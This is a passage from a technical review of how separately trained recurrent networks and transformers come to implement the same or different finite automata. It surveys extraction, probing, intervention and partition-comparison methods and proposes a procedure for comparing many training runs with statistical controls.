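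Suppose the delay lasts three steps and the response two, and training covers only these five steps. A slow-point network might output 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, and a limit-cycle network 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Their minimal automata are different because the outputs differ at the sixth step, even though they agree throughout the training period.

Training settings influenced which mechanism the networks learned:

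- For a given delay, high learning rates tended to produce limit cycles, while low ones could produce slow points.
- Longer delays favoured limit cycles. In a simplified model of the slow-point solution, the highest workable learning rate falls with the fourth to fifth power of the delay, so doubling the delay cuts it by a factor of 16 to 32.
- Adding a 30-millisecond period after the response made limit cycles much more common.

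The mechanism can also change within a single run. Kurtkaya and colleagues followed one network that first learned a line of slow points and later replaced it with a limit cycle. Networks saved at different times in the same run could therefore behave differently after the trial.

The costs that training penalises can have a similar effect. In their 2026 work on recalling a number after a delay τ, Qian and Pehlevan proved that, in a linear network, keeping activity low conflicts with resisting noise. For an input of 1, let $x(t)$ be the network's activity at time $t$, and let $q(t)$ measure how much a small push to each unit at that time would change the final output. Because the final output has to be 1,

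$$q(t)^\top x(t) = 1$$

throughout the delay. If the activity is small, the sensitivity must therefore be large. Adding up the squared sizes of $x$ and $q$ over time gives two totals, $E_x$ and $E_q$, which satisfy

$$E_x E_q \ge \tau^2.$$

With a delay of 10, a network with a total activity of 10 has a sensitivity of at least 10. Cutting the activity to 1 raises the minimum sensitivity to 100.

Qian and Pehlevan trained tanh networks to remember which of two inputs they had received. When they mainly penalised large weights, the networks stored the two inputs at two stable fixed points. When they mainly penalised activity, the stable fixed points disappeared, and the networks carried the memory in a brief burst of activity timed for the response. Both kinds of network can give the right output at the right time. But an automaton needs a loop to hold a memory for an unlimited time, and by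 Casey's theorem, a noise-resistant network needs an attractor for each loop. The networks trained mainly with the activity penalty lack these attractors, so they can't hold the memory reliably for much longer than their training required.

These mechanisms can also fail in different ways. In Ghazizadeh and Ching's *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021), networks learned four mechanisms for a working-memory task. The mechanisms differed in whether they used fixed points, limit cycles or both, and in whether the memory was a fixed point. In networks that stored the memory at a fixed point, noise could push the state towards the wrong one and cause a wrong response. In networks that stored it along a slow path towards a single fixed point, noise could push the state off the correct path.

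### Perfect scores on the wrong language

In formal-language tasks, networks that perform alike in training can differ because one has learned the wrong language. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings correctly. When they used L\* to extract an automaton from it, the search for counterexamples took only seconds to find short strings that the network misclassified. It accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, although none contains an @ sign.

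The test set didn't reveal these errors because it came from the same source as the training data. Many of its invalid strings were made by adding, removing, changing or moving a few characters in valid addresses, so the set probably included few strings like 25.net. Random sampling didn't find the errors either, even with 400 seconds to search.

The network had also learned a much more complicated language than the intended one. After about three minutes, L\* had proposed an automaton with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was almost random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe the network. They found a similar problem in a GRU trained on balanced parentheses, which classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly but accepted an unbalanced string. They called such cases "annoyingly frequent".

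Weiss and colleagues did not retrain the email network from other seeds, so it is unclear whether other runs would accept the same invalid strings. If they did, the runs could agree with one another and still all be wrong.

### Which differences are visible in training?

Turner and colleagues tested whether a network's activity on training inputs reveals how it behaves on other inputs. They measured features such as the speed and curvature of each network's trajectories and the distance between the trajectories for the two parts of the task. They trained a classifier on 90% of the networks to predict the type of graph from these features, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this 50 times.

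For interval reproduction, Turner and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Activity during training contains some information about the type, but far too little to identify it reliably. The classifier often confused the two most common types, which have similar dynamics during training and differ only after the Go pulse. On interval discrimination, it could distinguish networks with limit cycles from those without, perhaps because a curved path is already visible before the network completes a full cycle.

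Some differences are at least partly visible in the hidden states during training, such as whether a network uses one path or two for timing, or whether it cancels or suppresses an old rhythm. The resulting differences in output may appear only on inputs not seen in training. For example, a Go pulse may come before a late Set pulse, a response may repeat after the trial, or a network may accept an email address without an @ sign. Only these differences in output prove that two runs have different minimal automata.

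## Testing what a network represents, beyond its prediction accuracy

A network can fail to distinguish two states of an automaton and lose almost no accuracy if the states' outputs differ only after rare or long continuations. Suppose two states give different outputs only when the next ten symbols are all 1s. On random binary strings, this happens after about one visit in 1,024, so a network that treats the two states as one will rarely make a mistake. Researchers can find such errors either by testing the network on continuations that distinguish the two states or by examining its hidden states.

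### Choosing continuations that separate states

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simplified version of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns, each with room for n disks, until the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal if its column still has room.

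A model that ignores the board and gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 can score almost perfectly on a test that only checks whether its next move is legal. If each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, no column is full in $(1000/1001)^7$, or about 99.3%, of the possible states, and every move is legal in those states.

Vafa and colleagues test the continuations that distinguish one state from another. For two states, they define the boundary as the set of shortest continuations that are valid from the first state but not from the second. They then give the model two strings and compare the continuations it accepts after each. Because these models give every continuation some probability, a continuation counts as accepted only if each of its symbols has a probability above 1%.

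They use this comparison in two tests:

- **Compression.** The two strings lead to the same state, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. A pair scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Distinction.** The two strings lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is correct.

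Both tests are necessary. The Connect-4 model accepts every continuation after every string, so it gets a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of 0.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The state is the current intersection and the destination. They generated the training routes in three ways: as shortest paths, as shortest paths after randomly altering street lengths, and as random walks.

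| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersection decoded correctly | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two models rarely treated two routes to the same state alike, and they missed most of the differences between states. As a result, the shortest-path model handled detours poorly. It produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, but only 8% of the time when Vafa and colleagues gave each turn a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one. Detours at this rate did not affect the random-walk model.

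The compression test is strict, however. If a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other, the pair scores 0. The random-walk model can therefore score 0.50 without behaving very differently on half the pairs, and its success with detours suggests that many of the differences were minor.

For the board game Othello, a model trained on championship games did poorly on both tests, while one trained on synthetic games did well. The two models had scored about equally on checks of legal moves and decoded board positions.

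These tests still measure only behaviour, so a parity network that counts 1s modulo 4 would get perfect scores despite its redundant states.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a more direct test of the representation. The test fine-tunes a model on a few examples with randomly generated outputs, then checks whether the model extends these outputs to other inputs that lead to the same state. A network with different hidden states for 11 and 1111 could learn different new outputs for them, so this test might reveal redundant states that the original task does not. On problems about moving along a lattice, a transformer consistently did worse on this test than the other models, even though every model's top prediction was always legal when the lattice had five states.

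### Decoding the automaton's state

A more direct approach is to train a decoder, a classifier that predicts the automaton's state from the network's hidden state. Michalenko and colleagues did this for about 500 randomly generated regular languages, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states. They trained each network on 1,000 strings, half of them in the language. They ran the network and the minimal automaton side by side, recording the network's hidden state and the automaton's state after every symbol.

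The decoders were not very accurate, and they were less accurate for larger automata. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones, and even an oversized nonlinear decoder never fitted its training data perfectly. Michalenko and colleagues concluded that the networks had merged some of the automaton's states.

To find out which ones, they tried merging every pair of states, kept the merger that gave the highest decoding accuracy, and repeated this until only two states were left. Any merger makes decoding easier because the decoder has fewer states to choose from, so they compared their results with random mergers, which improved accuracy less. Relatively few well-chosen mergers were usually enough to reach 90% accuracy.

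Michalenko and colleagues also tested whether the decoded states followed the automaton's transitions. At each step, they decoded the state before the network read a symbol, applied the automaton's transition for that symbol, and compared the result with the state decoded afterward. Once they merged a few states, the predicted and decoded states usually agreed.

The merged states often had similar roles. In a language of simple email addresses, the first mergers joined two states that both accept any run of the letters a to d, but at different places in the address. In a language of dates, the mergers joined states that occur at the same position in the string. The first few mergers were the same in networks of different sizes, which suggests that the task, more than the individual run, determines which distinctions are weak.

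But by the Myhill–Nerode argument, a network that classifies every string correctly can't completely merge two states of the minimal automaton. So either these networks would fail on some continuations, or their hidden states differed in ways that the decoders missed. Later results, discussed below, make the first explanation more likely.

### What a successful decoder shows

Even if a decoder can recover information perfectly from a network's state, the network may not use that information. In the parity network that also tracks the last symbol it read, a decoder could recover that symbol every time, but it has no effect on any output. A less clear-cut example is the random-walk model of Manhattan. A linear decoder found the current intersection 99% of the time, but for half the pairs of routes that led to the same state, the model accepted different continuations after one route than after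 the other.

A decoder can also score well without finding the state at all. If one state is very common, a decoder can simply predict it every time. On Tomita's language 4, for instance, nearly all long random strings end in the rejecting state. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, corrects for this with the formula

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}},$$

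where acc is the decoder's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always choosing the most common state. If these are 95% and 90%, the decoder has recovered only half of what there was to find.

The decoder may also do the computation itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training a second decoder of the same kind on random labels. This decoder can succeed only by memorising, so its accuracy shows how much a decoder of this kind can memorise. Selectivity is the first decoder's accuracy minus the second's. As the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, low selectivity means we can't tell whether the decoder relied on relevant structure. In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiments, linear decoders were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

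The random labels have to preserve the shortcut that the researcher wants to rule out. In the language of dates, position largely determines the automaton's state, so a decoder could predict the state by counting symbols. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where decoders predicted whether transplanting a hidden state would succeed. Transplants from early positions worked more often, so a decoder could score well by recognising the position. One control gave all hidden states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the true labels within each position. All 50 main decoders did better than the second control, so they had used information beyond position.

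Two further controls compare the network with an untrained network and with one trained directly to report the state. The untrained network shows how much of the state is available without any learning. In an untrained transformer, the decoder found the right intersection only 10% of the time. The network trained to report the state shows what the architecture can represent. Allchin used this second control in a study of GRUs that learned by trial and error to steer an automaton into an accepting state. The GRUs received the symbols as input but not the automaton's state, chose about half of the symbols themselves, and were rewarded only at the end.

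GRUs trained directly to predict the automaton's state did so perfectly, even on strings four times longer than those in training, but the reward-trained GRUs often did not represent it. Allchin tested 103 permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state (parity is one example). For 86 of them, the decoder's recovery of the state stayed below the threshold. Most of these GRUs also earned little reward, but a few earned a high reward without representing the state.

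A linear decoder might fail on a small network that has all the information it needs. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) reports that GRUs with 48 or 64 units stored sequences in onion-like layers, which no single direction can separate, while larger GRUs stored the symbols in linear subspaces. A difference in decoding accuracy between two networks may therefore reflect how they store the states rather than which states they store.

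### Do clusters match the automaton's states?

Extraction methods that use clustering depend on the assumption that hidden states with the same meaning form clusters. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) call this the clustering hypothesis in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, the published version of the 2023 study mentioned earlier. They trained 1,416 networks (LSTMs, GRUs and two kinds of Elman network) on 59 regular languages and analysed the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate. They counted an LSTM's memory cell as part of its hidden state.

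They measured how well a cluster $k$ matches the true automaton with an ambiguity score:

$$\text{amb}(k) = -\sum_{q} p_{q,k} \log_{|Q|} p_{q,k},$$

where $p_{q,k}$ is the share of the cluster's hidden states that belong to automaton state $q$, and $|Q|$ is the number of automaton states. The score is 0 if the whole cluster belongs to one state and 1 if it is spread evenly over all of them. With four states, a cluster split 90 to 10 between two of them scores about 0.23, and an even split between two scores 0.5.

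In the results below, n is the number of states in the minimal automaton, and "perfect" means that every group had an ambiguity of 0. Logistic regression is a linear decoder, so it shows how well straight boundaries can separate the states when the true states are known. Mean shift is a clustering method that finds dense regions.

| Method | Uses the true states? | Average number of groups | Perfect, out of 1,350 |
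|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 8 | 1,235 |
| k-means, K = n | no | 8.5 | 49 |
| k-means, K = 4n | no | 33 | 432 |
| k-means, K = 8n | no | 67 | 783 |
| Mean shift, finest setting | no | 391 | 1,331 |

The hidden states therefore contained nearly all the required distinctions, but k-means rarely found them with only n clusters. Mean shift's near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks because it often divided a sample of roughly 2,500 hidden states into hundreds of clusters, and very small clusters are bound to be unambiguous.

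Muškardin and colleagues take the need for extra clusters as a sign that the networks learned non-minimal automata. This is plausible, and an automaton they extracted for Tomita's language 5 with K = 4n did have redundant states. But k-means also splits a single long or curved group of points into several clusters, so the extra clusters may not be separate states of the network. An ambiguity of 0 shows only that no cluster mixes different states of the minimal automaton, so two networks could both score 0 and still have different redundant states.

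These results help explain the merged states that Michalenko and colleagues found. Muškardin and colleagues trained on 50,000 strings per language and continued until validation accuracy had been perfect for three passes in a row. Their networks with lower accuracy tended to have higher ambiguity (a correlation of −0.80), and ambiguity fell during training as accuracy rose. Michalenko and colleagues used only 1,000 training strings, so their networks may not have learned all the distinctions between states.

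GRUs gave the clearest clusters and Elman networks with ReLU units the least clear, perhaps because tanh confines activations to a fixed range and ReLU doesn't. The hypothesis mostly failed for context-free languages that aren't regular, such as nested brackets. Of 600 networks trained on these languages, at most 16 had perfect clusters under k-means with K = 8n, whichever way Muškardin and colleagues defined the true states. Ambiguity also no longer depended on accuracy.

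### Changing the hidden state

Decoders and clusters show what information the hidden states contain, but not whether the network uses it. A researcher can test that by changing the hidden state and observing the effect.

The simplest change, replacing the entire hidden state, is uninformative. Suppose a researcher runs the network on a string u, replaces its hidden state with the one it has after another string v, and continues with w. The outputs on w will be exactly those the network gives when w follows v, because the hidden state is all that it carries forward. This is true of every recurrent network, including one that has memorised its training strings, so the experiment adds nothing to running the network on v followed by w.

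Model stitching, in which a learned mapping turns one network's hidden state into a replacement for another's, has a related problem. Grant (2025) points out in *Model Alignment Search* that the mapping only has to produce one workable hidden state for each behaviour. It can ignore the variety of states that the second network normally uses, so stitching can succeed even if the two networks do the task differently.

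A more informative experiment replaces each hidden state with the average of its cluster after every symbol. If the outputs on long strings don't change, the differences within clusters don't matter for those strings, and the averages work as the states of a finite automaton. The discrete codes that Koul and colleagues inserted into their networks had much the same effect. This test can mislead if the clusters are too broad. In the hypothetical parity network with clusters A to D, averaging A and B gives a hidden state of about (0.55, 0), which no string produces. If the outputs then changed, the cause might be that the network malfunctions at this hidden state, not that it needs to distinguish A from B.

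A researcher can also change only part of the hidden state. Suppose a network for Tomita's language 5 (an even number of each symbol) stores the two parities in separate subspaces. After the string 0, the number of 0s is odd and the number of 1s is even. After the string 1, the number of 0s is even and the number of 1s is odd. If the researcher takes the hidden state after 0 and replaces only the part that stores the parity of 0s with the corresponding part after 1, both parities should be even, and the network should accept. Since the network rejects both original strings, this result would be good evidence that it stores the two parities separately.

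In general, the relevant subspace doesn't line up with individual units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that learns a rotation $Q$ to separate it from the rest. The new hidden state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q\,h_{\text{target}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big),$$

where $D$ selects the coordinates to replace. Training adjusts $Q$ so that the network's outputs after the swap match those of the proposed automaton, and the researcher then tests it on new swaps.

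Grant used this method on GRUs with 128 units that had learned to count up to 20 objects. Swapping as few as four dimensions transferred the behaviour, both within a network and between networks trained from different seeds.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) tests a subspace of the hidden state by randomising the other dimensions. Its recurrent networks typically needed about 250 steps to converge on a solution, but only about 50 if they started from a hidden state saved after convergence. Keeping a small set of dimensions from that saved state and randomising the others still gave about 50 steps. Randomising the chosen dimensions and keeping the others raised this back to about 250.

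Interventions need controls just as decoders do, because any large enough change will disrupt a network. Allchin compares a change along the direction that encodes the state with an equally large change in a random direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes a similar control for transitions. Suppressing "kick neurons" stopped a network from moving between two clusters of hidden states, and strengthening them made it overshoot. Comparable changes elsewhere in the network did not disrupt the switching.

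An experiment that measures only outputs can't detect redundant states. For example, if a parity network also stores the last input symbol, changing that stored symbol doesn't affect the network's answers, so the researcher also has to track the hidden state after the change.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested whether their noise-trained networks recovered from disturbances. They started a network in one of its clusters, added random noise, and tracked the activations over the next few symbols. They repeated this 1,000 times. The activations converged on the expected clusters within a few steps, even when the noise had pushed some of them outside the range from −1 to 1. The result held for every starting cluster and every input string of five symbols.

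All eight clusters in the network for Tomita's language 3 were stable, so its redundant states were a real feature of the network, not an artifact of the extraction. However, Oliva and Lago-Fernández had trained the network to resist noise, so clusters in ordinary networks may be less stable.

### Cores shared by separately trained transformers

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) used interventions to look for what separately trained transformers have in common. An algorithmic core is a small subspace of the activations that is sufficient for the task (keeping only the core preserves performance) and necessary for it (removing the core reduces performance to about chance).

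To find the core, Schiffman looks for directions in which the activations vary and which also affect the output. Let $H$ contain the activations for many inputs, after subtracting their average, and let $J$ contain the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activations. A singular value decomposition,

$$H J^\top = U \Sigma V^\top,$$

ranks patterns of activity by the combination of the two. Mapping the top few patterns back into activation space gives the core.

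Schiffman trained three small transformers from different seeds to predict sequences over four symbols. At each step, the current symbol repeats with a probability of 75%; otherwise, the next symbol in a fixed cycle follows. Each network had 64-dimensional activations and a three-dimensional core. Accuracy was 74.8% both for the full networks and with only the core. Without the core, it was between 23.7% and 26.1%, close to the 25% expected by chance.

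The three cores lay in almost perpendicular subspaces, but a linear transformation could match them closely. Schiffman also fitted a linear rule for how each core changes from one step to the next. The eigenvalues of these rules were close to those of the true process. For example, where the true eigenvalue was 0.50, the fitted ones were 0.48 to 0.51.

A test with 12 seeds shows why controls matter. The two strongest correlations between networks were high even for random three-dimensional subspaces (0.89 and 0.65). Only the third correlation was clearly higher for the cores (0.95) than for random subspaces (0.16) and untrained networks (0.45).

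Much of the agreement follows from the task, however, as it did with odd and even strings in parity. The next symbol depends only on the current one, so an accurate network must represent which of the four symbols it has just read. Four distinct points normally span three dimensions, and the average next position is then a linear function of the current one, with the same eigenvalues as the process.

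The results for addition modulo 53 are more informative because the task allows several solutions. All three transformers learned to represent numbers as rotations, but they used different sets. With continued weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26, although one is enough. The extra rotations don't create redundant automaton states. Since 53 is prime, each rotation already separates all 53 possible sums, so another one repeats that information without splitting any group of inputs. The growth is therefore compatible with Merrill and Tsilivis's finding that recurrent networks tend to lose redundant states as training continues.

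The method would need two changes for recurrent networks. First, $J$ would have to include the outputs after many continuations, not just the next output, because a network may hold information that affects only much later outputs. Second, as with Dynamical Similarity Analysis, the researcher would have to fit a separate rule for each symbol and match all the rules with the same change of coordinates.

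Removal tests should be easier to interpret in recurrent networks than in transformers. All of a recurrent network's memory passes through its hidden state, so once an intervention removes a distinction, the network can't recover it from earlier input. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols, so information removed in one place may survive elsewhere. In six language models that had to choose the right name to complete a sentence, Schiffman found a core at the final position that was sufficient but not necessary.

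Whether a core would reveal redundant states depends on how the network stores them. If one unit holds the parity and another holds the rest of a count modulo 4, only the first affects the output, so the core would leave out the second. But a network with a nonlinear output function could store the count as four positions on a circle and move a quarter turn for each 1. The core would then include both dimensions of the circle, and the rule for the symbol 1 would have the eigenvalues i and −i. A network that tracks only parity, by flipping the sign of one number, would have the single eigenvalue −1, so the cores of two runs could differ even though their outputs agreed on every string.

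## How to compare many runs and hyperparameter settings

Finding out how often training leads to the same automaton takes many runs, with the same measurements on each. None of the studies described so far both trained many seeds and measured how far the networks' state partitions agree, but they provide most of the steps. The procedure below puts these steps in order and adds some new proposals.

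| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the level of equivalence to test | New proposal |
| 2. Train many seeds per setting and report failed runs | Huang and colleagues and Dave and colleagues trained many seeds; a full count of failures is a proposal |
| 3. Run every network on the same strings | Standard in studies of geometry, such as that of Maheswaranathan and colleagues |
| 4. Extract automata with two methods, and repeat each | Dave and colleagues used two methods; Merrill and Tsilivis repeated extraction on one network |
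| 5. Check each automaton against its own network on long strings | Adapted from Wang and colleagues |
| 6. Test whether the automata are behaviourally equivalent | Published; the paired search is a textbook method |
| 7. Compare the unreduced state partitions | New proposal, using a standard measure |
| 8. Compare geometry | Published, but leaving it until last is a proposal |

The order matters because a failure at one step can make the later steps meaningless. For example, if an automaton is not an accurate description of its network, we can learn little about the network from the automaton's partition.

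### Before extraction

The level of equivalence determines which extraction methods are suitable, since L\* can't reveal differences between partitions. Choosing the level first also stops the researcher from trying several and reporting only the one at which the runs agree.

All runs need the same stopping rule. Huang and colleagues stopped training at a fixed error threshold, then checked whether the remaining differences in training loss could explain their results. Within each condition, the standard deviation of the final losses was between 1% and 18% of their mean, and no trend in the losses matched the differences in dynamics. For automata, training should continue for a fixed number of passes after reaching perfect accuracy, because redundant states may still be merging.

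Some runs will fail, and the researcher should report how many rather than quietly replacing them with new seeds. If 12 of 20 runs succeed, any agreement among those 12 applies only to successful runs. A setting with many failures could look unusually consistent because only one kind of solution was easy to reach.

The strings should include all strings up to some short length and a separate sample of long random ones. Short strings may lead to states that the network never visits again, while long strings lead to the states it keeps using. For the long strings, recording only the final hidden state is best, since successive states within one string aren't independent observations. The sample should also reach every state of the minimal automaton reasonably often. If one state dominates, as on Tomita's language 4, any two accurate networks will seem to have almost the same partition.

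### Extracting and checking the automata

Each network's automaton should be extracted twice, once with a method that uses the hidden states and once with L\*. After minimisation, the two automata should match. If they don't, at least one doesn't describe the network correctly, and the researcher has to find out which before comparing runs.

To compare runs, a researcher should choose the clustering automaton that agrees most often with the network, then test it on new strings. Dave and colleagues instead chose automata by their accuracy on the language. If the automaton and the network give the same output on 10,000 long random strings, they probably disagree on fewer than 0.03% of such strings. They could still disagree on rare strings, such as a run of 200 consecutive 1s, so the check should also include the counterexample search of Weiss and colleagues.

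Extraction settings can create false differences between networks of different sizes. For example, Merrill and Tsilivis's cosine threshold of 0.99 suits networks of 100 tanh units. In a network of $n$ tanh units with activations close to −1 or 1, two states that differ in one unit have a cosine of $1 - 2/n$. With 400 units this is 0.995, which is above the threshold, so the states merge. The larger network would then appear to have fewer redundant states, even if both networks had the same partition. A threshold of $1 - 1/n$ would keep such states apart at every size.

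A fixed time limit for L\* can have a similar effect. Larger networks take longer to run, so L\* makes fewer queries and may stop at a smaller automaton. Limiting the number of queries instead is fairer.

Network size can also be confounded with the task. Dave and colleagues gave their Tomita networks between one and five times as many hidden units as each language's minimal automaton has states. Languages with larger automata therefore got larger networks at the same multiple, so comparing languages at that multiple also compares network sizes.

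### Conditional entropy between partitions

The partitions of two networks may agree partly, so a yes-or-no answer loses information. Conditional entropy measures how much of one network's state remains unknown to someone who knows the other's. Let $S$ and $T$ be the states that two networks reach after the same randomly chosen string. Then

$$H(S \mid T) = -\sum_{s,t} p(s,t)\,\log_2 p(s \mid t),$$

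where $p(s,t)$ is the share of strings that lead to state $s$ in the first network and state $t$ in the second, and $p(s \mid t)$ is the share of strings in $t$ that are also in $s$. The result is in bits. As *MCbiF* (2025), a paper on comparing clusterings, notes, it is zero if the second partition refines the first. Adding the conditional entropies in both directions gives the variation of information, which is zero only if the partitions are identical.

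To calculate it, the researcher counts how many strings fall into each pair of states. *The Bayesian Sorting Hat* (2017) gives the formula

$$VI(S,T) = 2H(S,T) - H(S) - H(T),$$

where $H(S)$ and $H(T)$ are the entropies of the two partitions and $H(S,T)$ is the entropy of the pairs.

The three parity networks A (parity only), B (parity and the last symbol) and C (the number of 1s modulo 4) give simple values on long random strings:

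| Networks compared | Entropy of each | Shared | Left unknown about the first | Left unknown about the second | Variation of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B and a copy of B | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B and C each have four equally common states, or 2 bits. Together they have eight equally common pairs of states, or 3 bits, so they share 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit.

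That shared bit is the parity, which every accurate network has to represent. Any two accurate networks share at least the entropy of the minimal automaton's states. A useful new measure is therefore the shared information minus this entropy. It is 0 for B and C and 1 for two copies of B, so it shows whether runs agree on distinctions that the task doesn't require.

Conditional entropy can mislead when a partition is very fine. If one network gives every string in the sample its own state, its partition refines every other partition, so the conditional entropy of any other network's states given its states is zero. The researcher should therefore report the conditional entropy in both directions and the number of states in each network. Rare strings add very little to the conditional entropy, so a small value doesn't rule out an important difference. If both directions are exactly zero, the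 researcher can use the paired search to check whether the two unreduced automata match on all strings.

### Controls

Extracting repeatedly from one network shows how much variation comes from the method. The researcher changes the sample of strings and the random start of the clustering, extracts again, and measures the variation of information between the results. Differences between training runs have to exceed this level to count as differences between the networks, just as Huang and colleagues compared their distances with a single-network baseline. The researcher can also check the procedure on a copy of a network with its hidden units reordered, since it should produce the same partition for the copy and the original.

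Randomly shuffling one network's state labels among the strings and recalculating the shared information shows how much agreement arises by chance. With four states per network and 10,000 strings, the result is almost zero. But with the same number of strings, two unrelated partitions with 200 equally common states each would appear to share about 2.2 bits, because most of the 40,000 possible pairs of states would never occur. A stricter control shuffles labels only among strings that reach the same state of the minimal automaton, which preserves the agreement that the task requires and removes the rest.

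Untrained networks show what the architecture contributes. The hidden state of an untrained Elman network with small weights depends mostly on the last few symbols, so two such networks may both group strings by their last symbol. If networks trained on parity also share this distinction, they may have kept it from the start, so it wouldn't be evidence that learning made them alike.

### Carrying hidden states from one run into another

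A fitted map tests whether one network can use another's hidden states. The researcher runs network 1 on one string and network 2 on another, transfers part of the first hidden state into the second, and checks whether network 2 continues correctly. Grant extends the subspace swap described earlier to two networks, each with its own rotation and an overall scaling factor. With one rotation per network, 20 runs need 20 maps instead of the 380 needed to map every ordered pair separately.

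Grant scores the maps on transfers that weren't used to fit them and reports the lower score of the two directions between networks. Transfers within a single network provide a reference, because we can't learn anything about the other network from a map that fails even there. Ordinary one-way stitching is more lenient. In networks that had learned to count, a stitching map restricted to two dimensions worked almost perfectly, while Grant's method needed about four.

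The map must not be too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any neural network to any algorithm. Even an untrained network usually gives different inputs different hidden states, so the map can recover the input and do the computation itself. In their experiments, flexible maps matched randomly initialised language models perfectly to an algorithm for choosing the right name to complete a sentence. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough.

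A linear map or rotation largely avoids this problem, but it still needs an untrained control. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much the map itself has learned. If stitching works as well from untrained networks as from trained ones, the result isn't evidence of a shared computation. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also recommends measuring success relative to the receiving network's own performance, so that a weak receiver doesn't make the map look worse.

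As with changes to a single network, checking only outputs can miss redundant states. A map from B to C can send B's even states to the counts 0 and 2, and its odd states to 1 and 3. C then gives correct outputs for every continuation, and a similar map works in the other direction. The researcher should also check whether the receiving network ends up in the state it would have reached by reading the source string itself. The strings 11 and 1111 both leave B in the state "even, last 1", but C should be at 2 after 11 and at 0 after 1111. A map from B sends that state to only one count, so at most half of the transfers on long random strings would reach the right state.

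Geometry comes last because it gives the weakest evidence about computation. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports some alignment in all three pairs of standard text-generating models, but transferring hidden states during generation worked for only one pair. A pair that included Mistral-7B had some of the best alignment scores but no measurable transfer. Once a researcher knows which runs share a partition, geometry can show whether they also arrange their states similarly.

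### How many runs are enough

Suppose all 20 runs in a setting match the minimal automaton for the task. If the true rate of exceptions is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest exception rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

| Runs, all in agreement | Exception rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
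| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Yamaguti and Nakamura found that a largely separate group of neurons produced the slowest rhythm in all 20 of their networks, while the faster rhythms shared neurons in ways that varied from run to run. The result for the slowest rhythm is good evidence of a common pattern, but about one run in seven could still be an exception.

This calculation needs a reference chosen in advance. The task provides a reference for behaviour but not for partitions. For partitions, the researcher can instead report how many runs have each partition and how often two randomly chosen runs have the same one.

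Comparing runs in pairs makes an experiment look larger than it is. Twenty runs make 190 pairs but are only 20 independent draws from the training procedure, and one unusual run affects all 19 of its pairs. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) gives a similar example from international conflict, where a change of leader in one country can affect its relations with every other country.

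Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, faced this problem when comparing 38 language models in 703 pairs. They write the value for a pair as

$$x_{ij} = \mu + g_i + g_j + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the effects of the two models, and $e_{ij}$ is specific to the pair. If these effects are independent, the average over all pairs of $M$ runs has the variance

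$$\frac{4\sigma_g^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{M(M-1)/2}.$$

The second term shrinks faster than the first because it depends on the number of pairs rather than the number of runs. With 20 runs and both standard deviations equal to 0.1 bits, the standard error is about 0.045 bits. Treating the 190 pairs as independent would give 0.013 bits, less than a third of the correct value.

In simulations in *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression* (2023), 95% confidence intervals that ignored such dependence contained the true value only 42% of the time with 50 units and 29% with 200. The rate fell with more units because the number of pairs grew faster than the number of units. Resampling units instead of pairs raised the rate to between 90% and 94%.

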